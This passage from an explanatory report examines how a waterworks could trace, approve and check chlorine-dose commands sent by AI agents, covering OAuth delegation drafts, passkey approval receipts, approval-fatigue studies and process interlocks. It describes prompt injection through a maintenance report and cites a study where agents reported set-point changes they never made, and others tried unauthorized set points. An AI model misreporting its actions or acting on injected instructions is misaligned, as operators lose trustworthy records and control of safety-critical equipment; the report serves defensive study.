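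These designs enforce limits well but are weaker at tracing commands. Neither necessarily records who added a restriction, and the plant's server may receive no indication that the planner delegated anything. To trace every command to Ana, the plant would have to require the agents to identify themselves in the token or log each grant separately.

### Limits on the total

Narrowing applies to each command separately, so an agent that may raise the dose by 0.1 mg/L can do so ten times in a row. *Provable Authority*, which is mainly about payments, proposes limiting the total as well.

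In this design, an organisation keeps a versioned record of who may act, for what purpose and within what limits. Each amendment adds an entry and keeps the old one, so an investigator can look up what an agent was allowed to do on the day of an incident. In the white paper's hypothetical example, Jane, a finance director, may approve payments of up to $100,000 but needs a second approver for any above $25,000. She lets a procurement agent pay approved cloud vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month, and the agent may not delegate further.

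Suppose the agent has $5,000 left of the monthly allowance and submits two $4,000 payments at the same moment. Software that only read the balance could approve both. ChainIT's system sets the money aside for one payment before authorising it, so the other fails.

An approved payment gets a single-use execution credential that lasts for seconds or minutes. The credential contains a digest of the exact payment, and the software connected to the payment network checks this digest before sending the money.

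A waterworks could use a similar credential for "set chlorine to 2.4", but a running total is harder to apply to dosing. Two payments of $4,000 always add up to $8,000, but raising the dose by 0.3 mg/L and then lowering it by the same amount leaves it unchanged. The plant would have to decide whether to limit the number of changes, the net change or the chlorine used. The design may also work less well in practice than described, because ChainIT is describing its own product and reports no trials. All the dollar figures come from an invented example, Jane's company.

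### Competing drafts for agents acting for users

Drafts for the IETF, which maintains OAuth, differ on where a token should identify the agent. Kasselman and colleagues put the user in `sub` and the agent in `client_id`, the existing field for the software that requested the token. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) uses the `act` field instead, because one registered client may represent many agents. It also adds an optional label such as `ai_agent`, which could help a receiver apply different rules to people and agents.

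The choice hardly matters for a plant with one dosing agent. But if a supplier ran hundreds of agents under one registration, an investigator with only the `client_id` could trace a command only as far as the supplier.

Thilina and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, focused on the moment of consent. According to the identity software vendor WorkOS, they added a parameter called `requested_actor` so that users would see the specific agent on the consent screen. Their draft expired in February 2026. A later draft, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), also covers evidence of consent and combines it with delegation through several agents. These documents are all proposals, so a plant that bought equipment for one of them now might have to change it later.

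### A trusted agent with a less trusted user

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it misuses its broad permissions for somebody who has fewer. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, describing a compiler that could write to a protected directory. A user who had no access to the billing records in that directory entered the records' filename as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote them.

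Suppose Ben, a trainee, is allowed to read the chlorine level but not change it. He asks the dosing agent to set it to 2.4 mg/L. If the agent uses the authority Ana gave it, the command passes every check and the log traces back to Ana.

Supporters of delegation would reply that the agent should use a token with Ben as its subject. The supervisory system could then detect that Ben has no right to change the dose. Blackburn and colleagues state the general principle that effective authority is the intersection of everyone's limits. McGuinness similarly recommends that, when access is sensitive, receivers check whether the actor may act for the subject.

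The reply works only if the agent attaches the right token. An agent that serves both Ana and Ben could mix up their tokens, especially if a language model chooses which one to attach. Kasselman and colleagues would keep all credentials away from the model. Ordinary code could then attach Ben's token to anything that came from Ben's session, whatever the model wrote. Prasad and colleagues want the authorization server to check that a token was intended for the agent trying to exchange it. They expect this to prevent some confused-deputy attacks but not all.

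### Hidden instructions

Prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the agent reads, is harder to handle. Whoever planted the instructions in the maintenance report has no session or token. The agent reads the report while doing Ana's work, so the resulting command carries her authority.

South and colleagues reply, much as SpruceID does, that structured permissions still restrict a model that someone has tricked. Keeping credentials from the model also stops it from revealing them. These measures limit the damage, but the trace still leads to Ana, who never wanted the change, and not to the attacker. Prasad and colleagues accept that a valid chain does not make a request safe or correct, and they leave that check to the receiver.

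An attacker could also interfere earlier, while a language model is turning Ana's instructions into rules. South and colleagues warn that an injected instruction could make the model write wider permissions than she intended. They suggest keeping this step separate from ordinary chats and having her review the rules, but acknowledge that reviewers miss errors, particularly in long policies.

### Chains that cross organisations

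Suppose the planning agent belongs to a company that optimises treatment for several utilities. The company's server issues the planner's credentials, and the plant must decide whether to accept them. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that an agent exchange its token for a grant that the other organisation's authorization server will accept, then present the grant to that server to receive a local token.

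McGuinness would identify each actor by a name and the issuer or naming system it belongs to, so that the plant doesn't confuse two companies' planners. When the plant's server copies earlier actors into a new token, only that server's signature backs those entries. If the supplier's server recorded the wrong person at the start, the plant would pass on the mistake. The standard format also doesn't specify whether the supplier's agent may act for Ana, so the two organisations have to agree on that.

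Stronger records can help. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes signed receipts that show which issuer added each actor. The signed steps in the Prasad draft let the plant check more of the history itself. But these steps lose much of their value as evidence if the companies don't keep the proofs, and the draft doesn't guarantee that every false token will be stopped when an agent and its own server collude.

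Limits must also keep their meaning when one agent passes them to another. The supplier might express a limit as 25 kilograms of chlorine a day. At a flow of 10,000 cubic metres a day, that equals 2.5 mg/L, but if the flow halves, the same limit permits 5.0 mg/L. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent reply with its structured interpretation of the limits, and that the user or the sending agent approve it. For a chlorine dose, a person who knows the plant should probably approve it.

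### Withdrawing a grant

Suppose the plant withdraws all of Ana's rights. Under RFC 8693, a token exchange is a one-time event that does not tightly link the old token to the new one, so cancelling Ana's grant does not automatically cancel the tokens that agents have derived from it.

The dosing agent could therefore continue until 10:10. Short-lived tokens also don't help much if a long grant higher up the chain can be used to renew them. The planner's grant lasts until 18:00, so the planner could keep obtaining ten-minute tokens for the dosing agent all afternoon unless the server checks before each exchange that Ana's grant still stands.

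Kasselman and colleagues regard short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation, but also describe systems that alert each other when someone's access changes. A system that receives an alert must stop using the cancelled tokens. Blackburn and colleagues would check the status of the underlying authority whenever someone relies on it. A recent signed status report is enough for a low-risk payment, but a high-risk payment requires a live check, and the system holds or refuses it if the current status can't be established.

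Holding a chlorine correction could leave a town with poorly disinfected water, whereas holding a payment usually only makes it late. A plant that requires live checks therefore also needs a way for staff to change the dose when the network is down. Macaroons and Biscuit tokens avoid the live check, but an offline receiver may accept one that the plant has cancelled. The plant can send the receiver a list of cancelled tokens or add a condition that requires fresh confirmation from another server, but both require a connection.

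## The view that a human should prove presence and approval

A delegation chain can lead from a command back to Ana even if she knew nothing about the command. Some engineers would therefore require a person to prove, before a dangerous command takes effect, that she is present and approves that exact change.

Part of the case for this view is that anybody can start another copy of an agent in seconds, and some agents will never identify themselves, either through neglect or because their owners want them to pass as people. A plant that requires human approval for dangerous commands can refuse any that lack it, without having to guess who sent them.

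However, K-water's models generate new settings up to 1,440 times a day, and no operator could consider each one. Supporters would therefore reserve approval for the few commands that could do serious harm.

### Proof of being a person

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed a credential for use across the whole internet that would let its holder prove to a website that she is a real person without revealing which one. They thought AI could not pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography, and the proposal relies on both limits.

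An issuer, such as a government office, would first check that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials. A passport could serve as evidence, because getting one requires in-person steps. The issuer would then give the applicant a credential, which she could keep on her phone. When a website requested proof, the phone would send a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that she holds a valid credential and reveal nothing else.

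Each website would receive a different pseudonym for the same person. A website could recognise somebody it had banned, but two websites could not link their records of that person, even with the issuer's help. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single body controls who counts as a person. With several issuers, one person could hold a few credentials but not thousands.

A person could also let an AI assistant show that it acts for a credential holder. The proof would stop one person from presenting a thousand assistants as the delegates of a thousand people, though it wouldn't make the assistant reliable.

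British Columbia already has a Person Credential, which Adler and colleagues cite as closely related to their idea. Later research suggests that the public may want something less private. For *Personhood Credentials*, Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people, who suggested periodic biometric checks, time limits and government supervision of the issuing system. Biometric checks and time limits would make a stolen credential less useful, but repeated checks could require more personal data. Government supervision may worry people who want to stay anonymous, and Adler and colleagues warn that a government might force websites to hand over records.

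They also expect people to lend or sell their credentials. If a website sets no limits, "authentication farms" might appear, where people pass the check and then hand their accounts to AI. Bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve each puzzle that websites use to keep bots out.

For a waterworks, the bigger problem is that proving someone is a person doesn't prove they have the right to change the dose. The plant needs to know that the approver is Ana or another authorized operator. The pseudonyms that protect a visitor to a forum would hide the name an investigator needs. Limiting each person to one credential helps against harm that requires thousands of fake accounts, but one real person could set the chlorine to 24 mg/L. A plant already knows its operators and can enrol a key for each of them in person.

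### Approving the chlorine dose with a passkey

That key could be a passkey, which is a private key stored on a phone, computer or USB security key. People mostly use passkeys to log in without a password. The standard behind them is W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026). In an ordinary login, the server sends a random number called a challenge, and the device signs it along with some other data. Delitz (2026) points out in *Passkey Signing* that this signature proves somebody just used the passkey, but not what they agreed to. The server can fix this by using a hash of the command as the challenge.

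Suppose the dosing agent proposes 2.4 mg/L, and the plant requires Ana's approval:

1. The control server writes out the command in a fixed format, with the register address, the new dose, the agent that proposed it, an expiry time and a nonce.
2. The server computes a 32-byte hash of this record and sends it to Ana's browser as the challenge. The page shows her the command.
3. Ana clicks "approve". Her browser puts the challenge and the site's address into a short text, the client data, and hashes that text.
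4. Her security key waits for a touch and checks her PIN or fingerprint. It then sets two flags, "user present" for the touch and "user verified" for the PIN or fingerprint.
5. The security key signs the flags, a hash of the site's name, a usage counter and the hash of the client data.
6. The server checks the signature with Ana's public key and confirms that both flags are set. It also hashes the command it is about to send and compares the result with the challenge. If everything matches, and the approval is neither expired nor already used, the server writes 240 to the PLC's register.

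If the agent changes the dose to 2.6 after Ana's touch, the hashes no longer match and the server rejects the command. An agent working inside her session could click "approve" but could not touch the security key.

The signature proves that somebody who had the key, and could pass its PIN or fingerprint check, authorised a signature tied to that exact command, but it doesn't quite prove that this person was Ana. W3C cautions that several people may know the same PIN or enrol their fingerprints on one device, which could easily happen in a control room where shifts share equipment. The standard's definition of user consent includes reading and understanding the prompt, but no flag records whether the user did so. Ana may have touched the key from habit, and the agent still chose the number in the command.

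The format is also a problem. Delitz notes that only software built for passkeys can read the result, so an auditor could not use ordinary document tools. A proposed extension would let a security key sign the command itself. As of September 2026, no stable browser supported it, and the only early version, from the security-key maker Yubico, was not for production use. The plant's own server does not need the extension, but it might help a regulator check an approval years later.

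### If the screen shows the wrong dose

Suppose an attacker controls Ana's workstation. The attacker asks the server for a dose of 24 mg/L and alters the page so that it shows 2.4. Most security keys have no display that would show the real dose, so Ana touches hers and signs the wrong command. The hash is correct, both flags are set and the server accepts the approval.

Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, a draft submitted to the IETF, calls this kind of deception the gravest risk in the whole protocol. Signing software must build what it shows from the exact data it hashes, but that rule doesn't help if the attacker has replaced the software. A plant could add other protections:

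| Protection | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate trusted display | Ana sees 24 on a device the attacker doesn't control | She may not read it, or the attacker may control that device too |
| Two-person approval | One careless or dishonest operator is not enough | Both may see the same false page, or work together |
| Key switch on the controller | Nobody can turn it over the network | It doesn't show who turned it or which command they meant to allow |

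The trusted display is the most direct defense against the false page. For the most serious actions, Schrock would show the important values on a second screen that receives them over a separate channel, for example from the system that will carry out the command. At the waterworks, the control server could send "chlorine, from 1.8 to 24 mg/L" to a dedicated handset. A second window on the same workstation would help little, because the attacker could alter both windows.

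Two-person approval mainly protects against people. EMILIA Protocol's *EP Architecture* (2026), from the company behind Schrock's draft, describes signatures from several people as the cryptographic form of the two-person rule. Under the draft, whoever proposed an action cannot approve it, and one approver cannot count twice. Schrock acknowledges that these rules don't stop two people from colluding or one person from enrolling under two names. Requiring two people is also expensive, and a small waterworks may have only one operator on duty at night.

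The key switch is the oldest of these protections and needs no cryptography. Many PLCs have one, with positions such as "run" and "program". In the "run" position, the PLC rejects changes to its program from the network, but it usually still accepts new set points, because operators send those all day. To protect the dose, engineers would have to wire a key switch to the PLC and program the PLC to reject any set point above, say, 3.0 mg/L unless somebody is holding the key turned. Staff can also defeat a switch by leaving it in the wrong position. In the 2017 attack known as Triton, on a Saudi petrochemical plant, intruders loaded malicious code into safety controllers whose key switches were in the "program" position.

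### Approval receipts

A passkey approval is useful later only if someone keeps it in a form others can check. Schrock's draft turns the approval into an approval receipt, a durable signed record that a named person approved one exact command.

The approver signs a hash of a record. The record contains a hash of the action, the policy that required approval, the agent that proposed the action, the system that should accept the approval, a nonce and an expiry time. In the draft's example of a wire transfer, the approval lasts fifteen minutes. The system that carries out the action marks the approval as used, so nobody can use it there again. The approver also signs denials, so an investigator could see whether Ana had approved or refused a dose.

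The finished receipt contains the action, the signatures, evidence that the approvers' keys were enrolled, and proof that the receipt is in a tamper-evident log. An investigator who has the log's public key and a trusted copy of the staff directory's top-level hash can check all this offline, even if the software company has closed. The check would not show whether the plant has since cancelled Ana's key, whether she understood the command, or whether the valve moved.

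A receipt also depends on the directory that links keys to people. A software supplier that controlled the directory could enrol its own key under Ana's name. Schrock therefore wants the organisation to sign the directory with its own key, or have an administrator or already enrolled approvers sign each new entry. In the first version, from June 2026, Schrock claimed to bind an action to "a named, accountable human approver". The August version refers to "an enrolled approver key" instead, which is a weaker but more accurate claim.

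The draft has no standing as a standard, and Schrock acknowledges that outsiders have tested it little. The three programs that check receipts in different programming languages all come from the same repository. A separately written program passed 164 tests in July, but those tests don't cover later additions. The draft also ranks installations by where they check approvals, and the strongest kind checks them in the system that carries out the action. If the check is in software in front of that system, somebody who controls the software can bypass the check.

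In a competing draft, Nelson proposes that the user sign the agent's scope and time limits in advance. Ana could sign "1.5 to 2.5 mg/L until six o'clock" once and go home. This is more practical for routine dosing, but Ana would be delegating to the agent, not approving any particular dose.

The largest effort in this area, which mostly concerns shopping, is a working group on authentication for agents. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body that promotes passkeys, announced the group in April, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. One of its aims is to let users authorise an agent's actions in a way that resists phishing, without giving the agent their credentials. Google and Mastercard have contributed designs for proving what a customer asked an agent to buy. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* lists "clear boundaries between user-initiated and agent-initiated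 actions" among the group's concerns, which is close to what a plant operator would want. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue*, also names GLEIF, which runs a global system of company identifiers, and the biometrics company iProov among the organisations working on human approval. None of this work is designed for industrial equipment, but a plant could probably reuse some of it at the operator's screen.

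### Whether people read what they approve

All these designs depend on Ana reading the command before she touches the key. Control room operators have long struggled with too many messages. Before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in eleven minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

Fewer messages don't help if people trust the computer too much, a tendency called automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people performed a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. An operator whose dosing agent has been right for months might trust it just as much.

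The most direct recent evidence comes from coding agents, which ask programmers for permission to run commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

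Anthropic used these results to justify replacing the prompts with its own classifier, so it had an interest in how they came out. The testers also had less to lose than Ana would, because they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. But 13.6 per cent is so low that a real operator could be several times as careful and still miss many dangerous commands.

People outside the software industry did better in another experiment, though not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's eighteen actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 96 of the 238 unrequested ones, or 40 per cent.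 Some approvals may have been deliberate, since 30 of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would be happy with.

Another group in Yan's study wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison with the others is not perfectly randomised. Still, these results give little support to the idea that people enforce limits better because they set them themselves.

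Programmers describe themselves as fairly careful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. About 48 per cent of the survey respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them and 21 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, with three hours to deliver some work, described reading nothing, testing the result and shipping it.

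The wording of an approval prompt matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect, so a user could approve a routine-looking request to run a script without knowing what the script would do. Most operators would have the same problem with a prompt reading "write 240 to register 16". If the prompt read "Raise chlorine from 1.8 to 2.4 mg/L", Ana could at least judge whether the change was reasonable.

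### Fewer approvals, for more serious commands

Supporters reply that these results count against constant prompting, and that operators should rarely be asked for approval. Schrock likewise restricts signed approvals to actions that are both high-risk and infrequent, and leaves the rest to automatic rules. At the waterworks, the agent might adjust the dose freely between 1.5 and 2.5 mg/L and need Ana's signature only outside that range.

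Some evidence suggests that people take bigger questions more seriously. Anthropic reports that users reject only 3 per cent of individual permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans its agent presents. Some of that gap may arise because plans need more changes, but the rejections show that people will say no. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77 per cent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Anthropic replaced most prompts with its classifier but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

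Yan's study is less encouraging. In a third group, a model approved eight harmless actions automatically and left ten for the user, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants allowed 46 per cent of those seven, slightly more than the people who had to approve all eighteen actions. Cutting out harmless prompts didn't make people visibly more careful, but ten prompts in about eleven minutes is still a lot. Supporters care about the case where a trained operator gives one approval a week and has to answer for the result. None of these studies tested that case, and there is little evidence for it.

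A plant could gather its own evidence. Schrock suggests tracking how long approvers take to sign and how often they refuse. If Ana always signs within a second, she probably isn't reading. Schrock also suggests running drills, with the approvers' consent, in which the screen and the command disagree. The drills would need a test system or a block on the real command, so that a command approved by mistake never reaches the pump.

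A fixed limit in the PLC is a better defence against a dose of 24 mg/L than even an attentive operator, because it would reject the dose every time. The operator's judgement is more useful for a change that a simple limit can't assess, such as a dose of 2.8 mg/L on a day when she knows that a contractor is flushing the mains.

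## The view that the command should be checked, whoever sent it

A chlorine dose of 24 mg/L is dangerous whether an operator mistyped it, an intruder sent it with the operator's password or an AI agent misread a maintenance report. Some engineers therefore care more about checking the command than identifying its sender. If the equipment refuses that dose from everyone, it can block the command without first establishing who or what sent it.

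Such a refusal also protects against a hijacked agent with a valid key, or a command that Ana approved without reading, and it needs no keys or registries.

Industrial plants have long relied on this kind of protection. An interlock is a rule that blocks an action under certain conditions. For example, it can prevent the dosing pump from running while no water is flowing. A safety function is an automatic protection independent of normal control. For example, a separate analyser could cut power to the dosing pump if the water leaving the plant contained more than 3.0 mg/L of chlorine. It would do this whatever the control system had ordered, and without checking anyone's identity.

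### Keeping AI off the path to the equipment

Supporters of this view would also keep AI from sending commands. In their December 2025 principles, CISA and its eight partner agencies similarly prefer designs that push data out of the plant without giving the AI system lasting access back in. Where data has to reach the business networks, they recommend one-way transfers through a buffer that staff can audit.

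At the waterworks, a server inside the plant could send flow, temperature and chlorine readings to the buffer every minute. An AI system outside the plant would read them and recommend 2.4 mg/L. Ana would see the recommendation on a separate screen and type it in if she agreed. Someone who hijacked the AI could give her bad advice but could not use its connection to write to the PLC.

The agencies tell operators to limit active control of equipment by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays, but they do not forbid AI control. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They are firmer about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

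The agencies also want every process that uses AI to be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds that trigger the switch. If the AI's settings stopped arriving, for instance, the PLC could return to a dose of 1.8 mg/L. Manual control only works if the staff still know how to do it, and the agencies warn that relying heavily on AI can erode those skills.

K-water's and Phaidra's systems, which send settings directly to equipment, are very different from the one-way design. The principles are voluntary, though, and leave room for interpretation. NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency and one of the nine authors, summarised them in a press release that recommends a separate AI system "where appropriate" and a human in the loop for "critical decisions". A plant could argue that changing the dose by 0.1 mg/L isn't a critical decision.

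A one-way design doesn't remove the AI's influence either. Ana may type in whatever the screen recommends, so the plant still has to check the number.

### Checking the dose against the process

*In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes Using In-Network Computing* (Kunze, Scheurenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to monitor a small water treatment plant in a laboratory. The simplest compares readings such as tank levels and pump speeds with fixed thresholds. Others check how fast a level changes, or whether the readings are consistent with each other. For example, if the pump is off and the valve is closed, the water level should stay the same.

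A plant can apply similar checks to a command before carrying it out. Suppose the waterworks sets these limits for every sender:

- **Range:** the dose must be between 0.5 and 4.0 mg/L.
- **Rate:** the new dose must be within 0.8 mg/L of every dose used in the past hour.
- **Consistency:** the predicted chlorine level in the water leaving the plant must be between 0.5 and 2.0 mg/L.

The consistency check needs a small model, because some of the chlorine reacts with substances in the water before it reaches the outlet. If the current dose is *d*₀ and the outlet analyser reads *r*₀, the water has used up *d*₀ − *r*₀. Assuming it uses up the same amount after the change, a new dose *d* should produce a reading of:

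*r* = *d* − (*d*₀ − *r*₀)

At a dose of 1.8 and a reading of 1.0, the water uses up 0.8 mg/L, so a dose of 2.4 should produce a reading of 1.6. The table shows what happens to four commands when the dose has been 1.8 for the past hour:

| New dose (mg/L) | Analyser now | Range | Rate | Predicted reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 1.0 | Pass | Pass | 1.6, pass | Accepted |
| 24 | 1.0 | Fail | Fail | 23.2, fail | Refused |
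| 2.7 | 1.0 | Pass | Fail | 1.9, pass | Refused |
| 2.4 | 1.5 | Pass | Pass | 2.1, fail | Refused |

A real plant would need a better model because the amount of chlorine used up varies with dose and temperature, and the analyser responds only after the water reaches it.

The plant accepts a dose of 2.4 in one row and refuses it in another because the water is different. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) examines the same problem in factory machines. A command to run a machine at 100 revolutions per minute may be safe when a protective light beam is clear and unsafe when something blocks it. A checker that receives only the text of the command can't distinguish the two cases. If it allows the command with probability *q*, it is right with probability *q* in the safe case and 1 − *q* in the unsafe one, so on average it gets exactly one of the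 two right, however good the AI model behind it is.

Taukoor and colleagues also gave four small, fairly old language models 15 such pairs, along with the rules and the state of the machine. The models judged both cases correctly in 0, 4, 11 and 13 of the pairs. Ordinary code that applied the rules got all 15 right, as expected, since the same rules defined the right answers. Newer models would probably do better, but there is little reason to use a language model to compare a few numbers.

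The checks also depend on the sensors. If the analyser were stuck at 1.5, the plant would refuse an increase it needed, and an attacker who made the analyser read too low could get a high dose accepted. Physical laws can help reveal false readings. For a tank with surface area *A*, the change in water level Δ*L* over a time Δ*t* depends on the flows in and out:

*A* Δ*L* = (*Q*ᵢₙ − *Q*ₒᵤₜ) Δ*t*

The level in a tank with a surface of 100 square metres should rise by 2 metres in an hour if the tank takes in 500 cubic metres and releases 300. If the gauge shows no rise, there may be a leak, a broken meter or a falsified reading.

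Nijsse, Su and colleagues (*Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, 2026) used software to find relations like this in records of normal operation from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant built for research. Five relations detected 12 of 35 recorded attacks, and nine detected 20. The method can only use quantities that the plant measures, so an attack on a part without meters may go unnoticed. It also found these attacks in recordings of what the plant had already done, whereas a command check has to work before the valve moves.

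### Tests against attackers with valid credentials

Blakely (2026), in *Checking DER Commands Against Grid Context Catches Credentialed Attacks Static Checks Miss*, tested a check that blocks commands before they are carried out. It protected solar panels, batteries and other equipment that received commands over Modbus on two simulated power grids. The attackers used valid identities, and in four of the nine scenarios they sent only values that operators also send.

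For each new command, the check finds the 25 past commands that operators gave to the same type of equipment under the most similar conditions, based on local voltages, the hour, the electricity price, total demand and the amount of sunlight. The check refuses the new command if its value is too far from the median of those 25. Blakely compared this with a simpler check of whether the sender usually commands that device and whether the value is within the usual range.

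| Commands | Refused by the simpler check | Refused by the context check |
|---|---|---|
| Insider switches off a zone's solar panels and batteries in a burst | 0% | 91.7% |
| Attacker switches them off in three daylight periods | 0% | 64.4% |
| Attacker cuts output from devices with the same vulnerable firmware | 0% | 56.2% |
| Attacker cuts solar output when prices give no reason to | 0% | 3.9% |
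| Attackers operate breakers | 94.2% | 0.1% |
| Legitimate commands | 16.26% | 1.28% |

The context check did badly on the price-based attack partly because most of the cuts Blakely tested were small. In a replay with a wider range of cuts, the check refused about half, while a version that ignored the conditions refused less than a fifth. It missed the breaker commands because it had no model of breakers. On the larger grid, about a quarter of the attack commands to solar and voltage equipment went to devices with no measurements nearby, and the check let all of those through.

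At 1,440 settings a day, K-water's fastest pace, a false refusal rate of 1.28 per cent would block about 18 legitimate changes daily. The simpler check would block about 234. Blakely doubts that operators could use even a one per cent rate without adjusting it first. His system also refuses a command if the checking service doesn't answer in time, so a waterworks that copied it could be stuck with the wrong dose during a fault.

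The operators in this experiment were simulated too, and the attackers couldn't falsify any measurements. The results are good evidence that checking commands catches attacks that identity checks miss. But Blakely kept an identity check in every set-up that refused unknown senders and commands outside the sender's zone, so the results don't show that a plant could drop its identity checks.

Detection was harder in a laboratory with real solar, battery and load equipment. *Data4Cyber* (Sen, Bader and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks there that included unauthorised set-point changes, false readings and false prices. A detector that looked for readings outside their normal range raised an alarm in 58.9 per cent of the seconds under attack, but also in 47.1 per cent of normal seconds. A detector that accounted for how the process behaves raised an alarm in 52.2 per cent of the seconds under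 attack and 11.1 per cent of normal seconds. Even the better detector would raise false alarms for about 400 seconds in every normal hour.

Both detectors learned what was normal from a single half-hour run, which may explain some of the false alarms. They also raise alarms about the process rather than block commands, so their rates aren't directly comparable with Blakely's. Sen and colleagues found direct set-point changes relatively hard to detect because the effects can look like ordinary variation.

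### Harm within the limits

If the plant in the chlorine example had only the range and rate limits, a patient attacker could raise the dose from 1.8 to 4.0 mg/L in just over two hours by setting it to 2.6, then 3.4, then 4.0. The consistency check would stop the dose at 2.8 mg/L if the water continued to use up 0.8 mg/L. But that check covers only the water leaving the plant, so a dose of 1.5 mg/L would pass all three checks and might still leave too little chlorine at the far end of the network in warm weather.

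Combinations of commands are harder to check than single ones. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes combinations of ordinary valve and pump states at SWaT that could overflow a tank or cut off the water to a later treatment stage. Checking each valve and pump separately could miss them. Supporters of command checking can reply that the plant should predict a command's effect on the whole process, but that takes more meters and a better model.

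Safety checks are also not meant to detect some bad results. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), an AI agent writes recipes for a coating machine whose control software checks every command again. A recipe can pass all the checks and still produce a poor mirror.

Agents pose a particular problem because they can send hundreds of commands before anyone notices a pattern. A good answer is a rate limit that covers all senders together. If each agent had its own limit, an attacker could get around it by starting ten agents or using several accounts. A shared limit on the dose applies however many agents or accounts there are.

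Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, applied limits of this kind to language-model agents at a real air-handling plant. A fixed safety layer checked which set point the agent wanted to change, the new value, the size of the step, the total change per hour and over the whole run, and the time since the last change. It refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Fifteen were for set points that the agent wasn't allowed to change in that run, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. The agents still reached their target in 12 of 14 runs. But this was one plant, and nobody was trying to defeat the safety layer.

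A limit common to all senders can also delay Ana. If an agent lowered the dose from 1.8 to 1.4, she could immediately raise it only to 2.2, and might have to wait up to an hour to set 2.4. If the agent had done nothing, she could have set 2.4 at once. The plant could give her a hand-operated control at the pump for emergencies, but then it would no longer treat all senders alike.

Joo and Kim's safety layer also treats human and automated commands differently. It checks whether a person has recently changed a setting, and it takes its limits on the size and frequency of changes from the plant's rules for automated commands. The coating machine's software checks what each command's key is allowed to do.

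Such differences make sense because limits that apply to everyone have to be wide enough for Ana in an emergency, and a hijacked agent can use the whole range. The plant could set tighter limits for the agent, but it would then need a reliable way to recognise the agent's commands.

### Whether the source matters at all

The strongest version of this view, that the source never matters, is hard to defend. If the PLC refuses a dose of 24 mg/L, the water is safe for now. The plant still needs to know whether Ana mistyped, somebody stole her password or an agent is malfunctioning, because each problem needs a different fix. An intruder whose first command fails may try a less obvious one.

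Joo and Kim conclude that the record of an agent's commands should be the safety layer's log, not the agent's own account. In at least four of their 14 runs, agents reported set-point changes they had never made. One agent sent no commands for more than three hours while reporting five changes, four of them with values it had supposedly read back from the plant. Joo and Kim knew whose commands were in the log because nobody else changed a setting during the runs. A waterworks with several operators and agents would need the log to identify the sender of each command.

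The nine agencies also want this information, and they recommend that operators keep logs in which the AI's identity is "distinct from any typical machine or user identifiers". If an agent used Ana's login, as in case C, the logs would not meet that recommendation.

A more moderate version is that the source matters when investigating a command but not when deciding whether to allow it. The PLC would apply the same limits to every sender, and the supervisory system would record who or what sent each command. This version is much easier to defend, and a plant could combine it with agent keys or delegation chains in the log.

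Even this version doesn't quite fit the agencies' advice to limit AI control without a human in the loop, because that advice makes permission depend on the command's source. A plant with a one-way connection can enforce the limit through its network layout, since an AI system outside has no route for sending commands. Once a plant lets agents write set points, it can no longer rely on the layout, and it needs a way to tell agents from people to enforce any rule that treats them differently.

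## Can anyone show that no AI was behind a command?

A plant can recognise its own dosing agent by its signature, but no key, token or log entry shows that no AI was involved in a command. A missing agent signature is weak evidence that a person acted alone, because an agent using an operator's login doesn't add its own signature.

Engineers have two main ideas for showing that no AI was behind a command. One is a locked-down computer that proves which software it is running. The other is a detector that looks for differences in how people and agents type, click and move the pointer. Both can make it less likely that an AI sent the command, but neither can rule out that an AI chose the dose it sets.

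### What each mark proves

An investigator looking into the change to 2.4 mg/L would check for three marks:

| Mark | If it is present | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
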